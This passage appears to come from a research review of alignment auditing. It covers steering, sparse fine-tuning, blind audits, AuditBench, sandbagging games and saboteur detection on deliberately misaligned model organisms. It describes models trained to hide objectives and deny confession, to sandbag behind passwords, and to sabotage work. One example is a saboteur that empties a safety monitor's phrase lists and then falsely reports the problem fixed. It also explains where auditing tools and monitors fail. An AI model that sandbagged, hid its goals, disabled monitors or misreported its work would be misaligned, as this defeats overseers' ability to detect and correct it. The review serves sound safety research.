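A null result, where the intervention doesn't change the organism's behaviour, is the hardest to interpret. The organism might represent the absence of oversight without using that representation, or the auditor might have chosen the wrong layer, pushed too weakly or estimated the direction badly. Researchers usually compute a direction by averaging the activation differences between many pairs of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work when the individual differences point roughly the same way as their average. When they don't, the average describes them poorly, and a failure to steer is weak evidence about the model. An auditor reporting a null result should therefore also report how closely the individual differences align with their average.

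Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran most of this design on a real pair. Their fine-tuned model was a small DeepSeek reasoning model that often backtracks, abandoning one line of thought for another, typically after writing "Wait". Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, does not do this. The team had both models read the reasoning model's solutions and computed a direction from each model's activations shortly before the backtracks. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack far more, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning had apparently attached a new behaviour to a direction that already existed in the base model.

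In the reasoning model, the direction had a larger effect than every alternative the team tried, including random noise. But noise also noticeably increased how often "Wait" appeared in text that otherwise seemed coherent, so a team that compared steering only with no steering would have attributed to the direction part of an effect that any disturbance can produce. The direction was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that contribute. The direction can cause backtracking but would be a bad detector of it, which is the reverse of the more familiar problem of a readout that detects something without causing anything.

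A single random direction can also mislead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from a category it labels "social", using 100 story openings at each of six strengths. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The real direction's effect was still clear, differing from the random one's by 18 to 34 points in the intended directions. Had the real direction's effect been smaller, the choice of random direction could have decided the result. Model B's auditor could use 20 random directions instead. If the real direction had no special effect, it would beat all 20 only about once in 21 attempts.

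### Behaviour that steering creates

In the most favourable row of the table, a certain artificial state makes the organism drop its warnings but doesn't have this effect on the base model. Even this result doesn't show that any prompt puts the organism in that state.

Steering a model's activations in a straight line can push them into states the model never reaches by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and found that the activations for related answers lie along a curved surface. Moving along this surface changed the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while moving in a straight line produced mixtures of answers far from the model's normal output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the same idea to explain steering. In its account, a stronger push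 moves the activations further from the region they occupied in training, and the output gets steadily worse.

The auditor should use the weakest steering that has an effect, and compare it with how much the organism's activations vary along the direction on ordinary text. If their component along the direction ranges from −2 to 5 across real conversations and the warnings vanish only when steering raises it to 40, the result is probably an artefact. The auditor should also check that the steered organism still answers unrelated questions properly, since a reply can lack a warning just because most of its content is missing.

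Ablation on prompts that contain the trigger is less open to this objection. The organism omits the warnings on these prompts without any intervention, and the auditor only removes something from the model's internal activity. If sensible warnings about the right danger then return, damage is an unlikely explanation, because damage doesn't usually make a model more careful. But the auditor must already have some idea of the trigger to run this test.

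### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Unlike steering, the limited-parameter fine-tuning method of Kane and colleagues does not require a direction. It does not require the trigger either, but the auditor has to guess the behaviour. The method is based on the idea that a model which already misbehaves in some hidden context needs only a small change to misbehave everywhere, while a model without the hidden behaviour has to learn it.

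The auditor collects blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, usually a few hundred, and fine-tunes the model on them for 100 steps. Only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters can change. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others whatever the model, so the auditor repeats the training with every parameter free to change and divides one score by the other:

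R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training everything).

If a model scores 48 out of 100 with 5% of its parameters trainable and 80 with all of them trainable, R is 48/80, or 0.6. A control model that scores 8 and 80 under the same conditions has an R of 0.1. Training too many parameters erases this gap between the two models, as does training so few that neither model learns anything.

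The first test used the five organisms that misbehave only under low oversight, which had not been distinguished from their controls by ten prompting attacks. The team trained each organism and its control on 450 examples of the organism's behaviour, with no mention of oversight in the system prompt. After training with 5% of parameters free to change, each of the five organisms showed the behaviour more strongly than its control. The gap was usually widest with 3% to 10% of parameters free, but for the organism that leaves tasks unfinished it was widest with 10% to 50% free.

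An organism might be easier to retrain than its control on any behaviour, not just its hidden one. Kane and colleagues tested this by training every organism on every behaviour. When only 5% of parameters could be trained, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not of the others'. None of the five learned the unfinished-task behaviour well under this restriction, including the organism that already had it, so an auditor relying on this test would have missed that behaviour.

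These organisms had already been trained on examples much like the auditor's, which should make the behaviour easy to bring back. The AuditBench experiment was a harder test because the team deliberately used behaviours that were related to the planted one but didn't match it. For an organism that invents citations, the 200 training examples added a wrong author to a reference that the user had supplied. For an organism that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples called for rapid deployment of powerful AI and dismissed safety reviews. All seven organisms that had passed the preregistered filter learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's parameters were free to change. But a comparison with the base model alone can't rule out that fine-tuned models are easier to retrain in general. The test that addressed this used the other set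 of organisms.

The team then tested behaviours that nobody had planted, starting with Gemma 3 27B's apparent distress, which the similarly sized Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not express. Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter's parameters to become as distressed as it did with all of them, while the other two models fell short at those fractions. In a comparison between behaviours, 5% was enough for distress, but Gemma needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds. The useful fraction seems to vary between experiments, so auditors have to try several and decide in advance how to combine the results.

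The clearest result came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With 5% of parameters free, R was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for each of the two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. This agrees with the large prompt search, which found the false claims but neither control behaviour. But developers train chat models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and probably put less effort into preventing false claims about running code. The training used in this test may therefore have had more resistance to overcome for the controls, which would produce the same gap even if the model had no hidden behaviour. Better controls would be things that the model never does but that its developers had no particular reason to train against.

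Kane and colleagues do not claim to have a working audit tool. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and they do not know how similar the training examples must be to the hidden behaviour. An auditor who tests 100 suspicions needs 100 sets of examples and controls for each. A positive result also leaves the trigger unknown.

### Audits that erase what they look for

Other audits fine-tune an organism to make it more honest and then prompt it to report any hidden behaviour. The extra training risks removing the planted behaviour, so that the organism reports a behaviour it no longer has.

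A small research team found this with an organism built from Llama 3.3 70B. The organism follows secret instructions encoded in the user's message, such as an instruction to reply in Polish, and denies having done so. The team tested it on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained a secret instruction. Before the audit, it followed the instruction 81% of the time and admitted doing so less than 1% of the time.

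The team then applied self-report fine-tuning, a method for drawing out honest answers that two of its members had helped to develop. They trained the organism on two-turn conversations about exam questions. In half of them the assistant gave a wrong answer and then admitted it, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. Afterwards, the rate of confession on prompts with a secret instruction rose to 59%, but the organism now followed only 8% of those instructions. It confessed 103 times and followed the instruction 14 times, so at least 89 of the confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of the prompts that contained no secret instruction.

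Honesty training was not the cause, because only 500 examples of ordinary questions and answers cut obedience from 82% to about 8%. Decoding is a delicate skill that further training could easily disrupt, so the team repeated the experiment on an organism that only had to avoid the word "smile". After 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. In a test of just 25 questions, an AuditBench organism trained on documents to flatter users went from flattering on 22 of them to none.

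Tests of general ability would not reveal the loss. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found the same problem when the trained behaviour was desirable. They studied versions of Qwen3-32B trained on a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less likely to misbehave in order to preserve themselves. Later training on harmless data could erase this effect without changing scores on a difficult science exam. The behaviour lasted longer when the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary replies.

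How the organism was made also matters. A separate group trained organisms with 15 different triggers and behaviours, then trained them to talk like pirates. Organisms made by adjusting all the weights kept their planted behaviour much better than those made with low-rank adapters, the usual method for auditing organisms. Even in the more robust organisms, pirate training reduced the planted behaviour by about a quarter on average before the model had lost 10% of its mathematical ability.

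An auditor who fine-tunes an organism therefore has to measure the expression rate again afterwards, and count a confession only if the organism showed the confessed behaviour in that conversation. It also helps to repeat the audit with irrelevant training data, such as pirate talk, in place of the honesty data. If confessions rise just as much, the increase is not specific to the honesty data. Limited-parameter fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because it trains towards the suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model reaches it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the organism is unchanged once the auditor stops, but the organism with secret instructions did not confess reliably when the team steered it towards honesty.

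### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

An auditor might get good results on every control and show that a direction for deception is active and causes the organism's replies. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence would still not persuade the people who have to act on it. Withdrawing a model or slowing a company's work is expensive, and decision-makers would have to trust a method they can't check, applied to a system that has not visibly done anything wrong. The post predicts that they would refuse even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support, and concludes that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

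This is a prediction about people, and the post offers little evidence for it. One commenter thought the conclusion was probably right and suggested checking it against history, such as the evidence that led governments to ban CFCs. Another pointed out that doctors act on recordings of the brain's electrical activity when the patient has no outward symptoms, because experience has linked certain patterns to illness. The post's author doubted that a similar track record would make much difference unless the method had caught misalignment many times in models that companies use. Model organisms can supply part of such a track record, but their misalignment is put there deliberately.

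Other commenters objected that hardly anyone plans to rely on internal evidence alone. A researcher who understands what a circuit does can write a prompt that makes the model visibly misbehave. Redwood Research largely agrees, and names this as one of the main uses of internal methods. Internals can also help explain behaviour that people have already seen, for instance by indicating whether an AI that sabotaged research did so by accident. A company's own safety staff may reasonably take precautions on evidence that would not convince a regulator.

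The post also warns that, with enough optimisation, an auditor could probably find some input that makes any model look misaligned, so the audience needs to see that the auditor did not search too hard for one.

### Returning to ordinary prompts

For model B, the auditor can next run the organism on varied system prompts, without altering anything, to see which ones activate the direction most. If most of those prompts state that nobody checks the replies, the auditor can propose a trigger and a behaviour in words.

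The auditor should test that proposal without using any of the texts that led to it. The auditor writes 100 new questions that involve a danger and asks each one under two system prompts, which are identical except that one says a reviewer checks every reply and the other says nobody does. The organism and the base model answer all of them with no steering or extra training. Suppose the organism leaves out the warning in 88 of the unreviewed cases and 3 of the reviewed ones, while the base model leaves it out in about 3 of each. The auditor then has evidence that anyone can reproduce by typing the prompts and that isn't open to objections about artificial activations.

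An auditor who tries enough candidate triggers may find one that works even on a model that was never trained to have a trigger. To check for this, the auditor reports how many candidates they tried before finding one that worked, and runs the same search on a control model. If 40 attempts on the control also produce a system prompt that makes it careless, the result for the organism is much weaker evidence of a trained trigger.

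The search may also fail. Steering might make the organism drop its warnings when no prompt the auditor tries does. The auditor can then report what the steered model does and give a reason to keep looking, but has not shown that the organism would ever leave out a warning for a user.

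## Blind audits by research teams and AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers made the difficult choices before the auditor began. Zhong and colleagues told their auditor what kind of question each organism answered, and Minder and colleagues chose the layer, the token positions and the web text. In a blind audit, investigators make such choices themselves, without knowing what the makers planted. They decide where to look and which of many odd results to pursue, then commit to an answer that somebody else grades.

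A blind audit measures a tool together with the person or AI agent using it, because a tool that works when researchers choose its input may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what input to choose. Suppose a lens produces "unreviewed" and "skip" whenever the hypothetical model B reads that its replies go out unfiltered. An investigator who never gives the model such a text will never see those words, and one who does may overlook them among hundreds of others while pursuing a different theory.

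### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of their model organism, which exploits errors in reward models. An information barrier separated the people who trained it from the four teams that investigated it. The teams had different levels of access to the model. Three could search a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth had no access to the data.

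After a period of open investigation, each team was told one behaviour the organism had acquired. It then had to explain the cause and list everything else the organism did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. This test is harder than AuditBench's, which requires only one correct guess out of ten.

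Auditors easily found odd behaviour. For example, an auditor might notice chocolate in a sushi recipe and ask the model why it was there, and the model would answer that it adds depth of flavour. Some investigators asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, as a fake private note about what it should avoid mentioning, and the model sometimes continued the note by naming reward models. Some used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts were active in the model.

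Three teams submitted a correct answer. Their key step was finding the very small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the errors there or ask the organism to list them, which it would do even though it hid its objective.

The team without training data failed, which suggests that the data mattered a great deal. But this is one result from one team, and the teams also had different access to the model. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. They also point out that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's faults.

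### What the autoencoders added

In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the organism texts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active autoencoder features until finding one about reward-model errors. The texts that activated this feature most strongly came from the training data and led the researcher to the documents.

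This quick win does not show that the autoencoder found anything an ordinary search of the data would have missed. At first the autoencoder seemed to have revealed information missing from the organism's answers. Marks and colleagues then considered a simpler explanation, that the researcher's prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They gave the same prompt to semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents just as effectively without using the organism.

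Semantic search of the training data fails when the query is a symptom. Searching with the text of an omelette recipe that contains chocolate returns other recipes. But the features active while the organism writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors as well as some about cooking. Marks and colleagues switched the reward-model features on and off and established that these features help cause the chocolate to appear. This result is much better evidence for the value of examining internals, because it connects a behaviour to a cause that shares no words with it.

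However, the team that did this already knew the answer. The autoencoder had also been trained on the synthetic documents, so it could have learned features for their contents. An auditor using a ready-made autoencoder would not have that advantage.

Sheshadri and colleagues did use a ready-made autoencoder in their open replication of the organism, after trying two black-box methods. One was the third-person description mentioned earlier. The other, user persona sampling, has the organism write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training against confession usually covers only what a model says as the assistant, so the model may reveal more in another role. With the original organism, 1.2% of user persona samples revealed something about the reward-model errors.

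The team ran each method 100 times on every stage of the replication. Both methods often exposed the objective before the last stage, which trained the organism not to confess, but almost never did after it. Before that stage, one invented user complained about unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies of the habit in AI models. Afterwards, the invented user only asked the organism what its purpose was.

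The autoencoder still provided a lead. The team summed each feature's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in one of the organism's training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active when the organism quoted a country's population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also on the documents about reward-model errors. These behaviours have nothing obvious in common, so a feature active on all of them suggests that they share a mechanism.

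An auditor might not have recognised the feature's importance, because in the original Llama model it responds mostly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, and only partly to text about machine learning. The researchers already knew the list of errors when they examined the feature. They did not run a blind audit, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

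### An AI investigator and 56 organisms

Audits by people are hard to repeat, because nobody can investigate the same organism afresh after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, addressed this by replacing the human teams with AI agents. An agent starts each audit with no memory of the previous one, so researchers can repeat the audit many times and compare tools.

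AuditBench extends this approach to 56 organisms, four for each of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues produced the four by combining two ways of planting a behaviour (conversations or documents) with two ways of training against confession (SFT or KTO). Several behaviours appear only in a particular context. For example, one organism favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating training data.

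According to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark, KTO reduced the confession rate on test prompts from about 9% to 1% for organisms made from conversations, and from about 51% to 2% for those made from documents. SFT reduced the rates less. The experiments on truncated weight differences used slightly higher starting rates.

The KTO figures probably predate a correction to the training data. When the team checked 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours it had not planted, it found that many KTO organisms continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. A bug had replaced replies with user messages in about 11% of the KTO training pairs. The team fixed the data, retrained the organisms and repeated its experiments. The bug could have made the audits harder or easier, since an invented user message is a distraction but can also hint at what the organism's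 training conversations were about.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each audit it writes 25,000 tokens and then submits its ten guesses. It can always chat with the organism over several turns and add to its system prompt. In the default configuration it has nothing else. The other 12 configurations each add one tool:

- **Black-box tools.** The agent can prefill replies, sample user messages, or have the organism continue raw text outside any chat format. A fourth tool supplies reports from Petri, an automated auditor that has already held about 318 conversations with the organism, of which the agent sees the 50 most concerning or bizarre.
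- **Scaffolded black-box tools.** These are versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all on the organism and returns the results. The agent can give a hint about what to try.
- **White-box tools.** The agent can steer the organism towards honesty or towards confession, or read the output of an autoencoder, the logit lens or an activation oracle.

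The team ran 16 audits of each organism in each configuration, or 896 audits per configuration. The success rates below are averages over all 56 organisms.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
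| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering the model towards confession, but neither performed as well as the scaffolded tools. The logit lens and the autoencoder helped little with any type of organism.

### Why scaffolded prompting led

The scaffolded and plain versions of a tool give the agent the same kind of access to the organism, so access cannot explain the gap of 17 to 23 percentage points between them. The agent made poor use of the plain versions. In two-thirds of the audits where it had plain text completion, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often prefilled words that the organism would probably have said anyway. With the scaffolded tools, the agent doesn't have to keep trying or think of new variations itself, because one call returns up to 100 varied attempts.

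Most of the improvement came from organisms trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these organisms when they had SFT against confession, and in 82.6% when they had KTO. An organism trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's strange behaviour will readily write more of the same when asked to continue a text. The Qwen versions did this spontaneously in the leaks Arcadia Alignment reported.

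User sampling exploits training conversations in a similar way. The default agent rarely identified the organism that praises only Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the organism generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of one trained on conversations.

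The comparison is not entirely fair to the white-box tools. The agent can use the autoencoder, lens and oracle tools only on a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. If it suspects bias about regulation, it can tell a scaffolded tool to focus on that subject, but it cannot ask the oracle what the organism computes while reading about a particular law. The white-box tools also don't subtract the base model's activations, although subtraction improved results in other experiments. The ranking therefore applies to these particular tools, and other tools built on the same internals could do better.

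### Why white-box tools helped mainly on easier organisms

The five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on organisms with document training and SFT against confession, compared with 40.2% for the default. That average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below the default, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained organisms with SFT, the white-box average was roughly the same as the default. On KTO organisms, it was 3.5 points below the default after document training and 3.8 points below after conversation training.

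A likely reason is that a tool limited to 50 generic prompts needs an organism that represents its planted behaviour most of the time. Training on documents tends to produce such organisms, as the experiments on activation differences showed. In AuditBench, the documents also link the behaviour to the name PRISM-4, which appears in the system prompt of every audit. An organism trained on conversations may represent the behaviour only in situations that call for it.

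The organism that is sceptical of AI regulation is the easier case. When this organism had been trained on documents and given SFT against confession, the default agent identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. The autoencoder showed the agent features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 audits. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. Access to internals clearly helped, but the agent succeeded in 15 audits with each of two methods that don't use internals, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

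The tools gave little or no help with the most difficult organisms, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for organisms trained on documents and then with SFT. A team that tested its tool only on the easier organisms could have concluded that it worked well in general.

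### When accurate output fails to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. A judge that knew the planted behaviour read the tool's outputs one at a time and decided whether each would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents that ignored a tool or used it badly, as with text completion. But some agents trusted a tool too much. Agents that read the Petri reports questioned the organism only about a third as often as the default agent. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which agents without the reports almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours do.

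The reports did help with behaviours that take several turns to appear. With them, the agent identified organisms that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them. But it identified organisms that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 audits, down from 60. Missing information is unlikely to explain this drop, since the agent could still ask all the questions that had worked before.

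Honesty steering made the model organisms report faults they did not have, and the auditing agent pursued these false reports. Wang and colleagues' auditor had similarly pursued an invented prescription.

An agent can see the right evidence and still not work out what it means. For the organism that writes code to pass specific test cases, the autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for this behaviour. Another organism becomes more and more peppy as a conversation continues. The Petri reports described this directly, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy. The judge had an easier task in both cases because it already knew what the organism had been trained to do.

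Some of the gap probably reflects the abilities of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the 2025 audit, a human researcher used a feature to find the correct answer within 90 minutes. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent would also learn more from ordinary chat, so the added benefit of white-box tools could grow or shrink.

### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

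Every model in AuditBench and the 2025 audit had something for the auditors to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included benign models, so its auditors could also raise false alarms. Sandbagging means scoring below one's ability on a test, which could lead a developer to underestimate a dangerous model. Each sandbagging organism did at least 10 percentage points better on some test when the prompt contained a password, so its makers could prove that it had an ability it was not using without the password.

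Each game had five models and a blind auditing team of three or four people. To win, the team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow. The team could compare each model with a small trusted one, Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the other models in the game. The rules also barred the team from trying to identify the organisms' base models, so it could not use model diffing.

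In a trial game with simple model organisms, the team spent 40 person-hours and caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. It became moderately suspicious of the other after trying different prompts, and it raised no false alarms.

The final game had new and harder models. In its first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train them. It received no feedback between the phases. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

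| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model of five correctly in phase one and two of five in phase two, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. After phase one, it recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. Its one correct classification in that phase was also doubtful, because the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak was not, than on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the auditors believed.

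Black-box methods produced most of the mistakes in phase one. The team looked for prompts that caused a surprising rise in test scores, which might mean that a model had been holding back. But benign models improved about as much as sandbaggers, sometimes in response to irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Transcripts were just as misleading. The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a more capable model, but Yew was functionally a copy of the trusted reference model.

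**White-box methods** did better, but the team gave them little weight. It trained probes to distinguish a model's activations under instructions to be honest from those under instructions to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the probes also responded to harmless verbal habits in some models, and the team could not tell these false signals from real ones. To check the probes, the team told each model to sandbag and looked for a rise in scores. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team rightly disregarded its probes. The team never became confident enough in Cedar's probes to overrule its own reading of the transcripts.

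Training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. In phase two, the team fine-tuned each model except Yew repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests. Maple's did not, which made the team less suspicious of it. However, Baobab improved by 10 points on a difficult science exam, and even the trusted reference model gained 10 points on one test, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking, and the team wrongly cleared it. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to train any model on the hacking challenges.

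After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they investigated what might have worked. Training Oak on a single solved hacking challenge raised its score by about 35 points, which they believe would have convinced the team. Giving Oak the password raises its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain did not come from undoing the sandbagging. Calibrating the probes on a broader set of ordinary conversations would have removed a false alarm about Maple.

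Taylor and colleagues also tried methods that the blind team had not used in the game. Adding random noise to a model's weights can raise its score by disrupting sandbagging. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the normal score on tests where a model sandbagged and 1.04 times on tests where it did not, but the difference was too inconsistent to rely on. Autoencoders showed features related to errors and hedging in Cedar and Oak. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor might have found that suspicious too. Taylor and colleagues say that these later successes are not strong evidence that the blind team could have won.

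The two games involved ten models, four of them sandbaggers, and a single auditing team, which is too small a sample to estimate how often any method succeeds. A team that had trusted its probes more or scheduled its training runs differently might have got a noticeably different result with the same tools.

### Three saboteurs found in transcripts

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They made three saboteurs from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when the work seemed to be Anthropic's own. The researchers did not train them to hide this from an auditor. Two benign models, including the internal version itself, served as controls.

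Petri generated the evidence, about 2,100 conversation transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit. It could write the opening of a model's reply and see the scratchpad where the model reasons before answering. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study Petri's reports and judge each model. The published account describes no use of activations, weights or gradients.

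Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the monitor's lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases return nothing, then reported that it had solved the problem.

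Petri alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. As in AuditBench, the tool produced the right evidence but not the right conclusion. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but the sabotage was lost when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the average scores of two saboteurs did not stand out. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those with the highest scores for bizarre behaviour.

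The scratchpads and prefilled replies also drew out statements of intent, which a saboteur made in another way might not produce. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the result depended on these statements, because Bowman found openly destructive actions by all three models. The more important limit is that the sabotage was overt. If a model made its work slightly worse in ways that looked like mistakes, no single transcript would be incriminating, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors did badly with such models.

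### Which successes needed internals

Bowman needed only text to audit the saboteurs, and AuditBench's highest success rates were also achieved with text alone. The three successful teams in 2025 needed training data. One reached it through an autoencoder, but a text search would have led to the same documents. Catching Cedar required permission to fine-tune the model, which a developer can offer through a restricted service without letting auditors see weights or activations. The probes had pointed to Cedar earlier, but the team did not act on the results.

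The activation oracle and the autoencoder helped AuditBench's agent find the organism that is sceptical of regulation, which it nearly always missed with ordinary chat. The agent found it at least as often with scaffolded prompting, so it did not need internals here either. The chocolate omelette is the clearest case in which people used internals to explain something that a search of the training data could not explain, but those people already knew the answer.

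## How far a finding or a clean result carries

The success rates in these audits were measured on particular sets of organisms. A developer applying the same tools to a new model needs to know whether the rates would hold for that model, and what to conclude if the audit finds nothing.

### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

Szablewski and colleagues built a suite of 61 organisms to compare training methods, using two models of about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted each behaviour (mentioning submarines, favouring Italian food or stating false facts about baking) with seven methods. One method, which they call integrated, repeats OLMo's original preference training with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added. The other six start from a finished chat model and use DPO, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount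 of unrelated data.

The team matched how often the organisms showed the planted behaviour, so differences in that rate cannot explain large differences in how easily the behaviour could be read from their activations. The table shows five OLMo organisms trained to mention submarines. The team ran each organism and its base model on 10,000 chat exchanges and applied the logit lens to the difference between their activations. The last column gives the average probability that the lens assigned, at the final layer, to words related to the planted behaviour.

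| Training method | Expression rate | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The lens gave relevant words 20 times as much probability in the organism trained only on conversations as in the integrated one, even though the conversation-only organism mentioned submarines slightly less often. An auditor using the lens could hardly miss the planted behaviour in that organism but might easily overlook it in the integrated one.

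This ranking of methods does not carry over to other behaviours and tools. With activation oracles and steering, the integrated organisms were among the hardest to read for every behaviour, but with the logit lens, the integrated Italian-food organism scored highest in its group, at 2.4%. A figure that low may be mostly noise. Changing the layer or switching the base model from OLMo to Gemma also changed some rankings. Submarine organisms trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets, and the team does not know which features of the data caused this.

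Chance differences between training runs probably do not explain these results. The team retrained the OLMo baking organisms twice with the data in a different order, and most scores barely changed. However, the tools generally performed poorly on the baking organisms, which left little room for the scores to vary.

Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo organisms, it made the planted behaviour substantially harder to find in two cases, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that adding such data weakened the traces of training, but they did not hold expression rates constant. Mixing in chat data to make a benchmark more realistic therefore does not necessarily make it harder.

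### Organisms that learn from other organisms

The team trained 96 further organisms by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's replies. Most of the teachers were organisms from the original suite, and the rest were ordinary models given written instructions to show the behaviour. No student shared its teacher's base model, because a student that does can pick up traits through subliminal learning. The team also tried to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

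To test whether an activation oracle could reveal the behaviour, an AI investigator read the oracle's descriptions of activation differences on unrelated prompts and guessed what fine-tuning had changed. Each guess was judged using two prompts, one for whether it had the right topic and one for its details. On average, 41.1% of these verdicts were favourable for directly trained organisms, compared with 16.3% for students of trained teachers.

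Students of DPO organisms were the hardest to read, at 5.6%, while students of conversation-trained organisms averaged 28.9%. Mixing unrelated data into the students' training again had unpredictable effects, lowering the score by 17.4 points for students of conversation-trained organisms and raising it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained ones.

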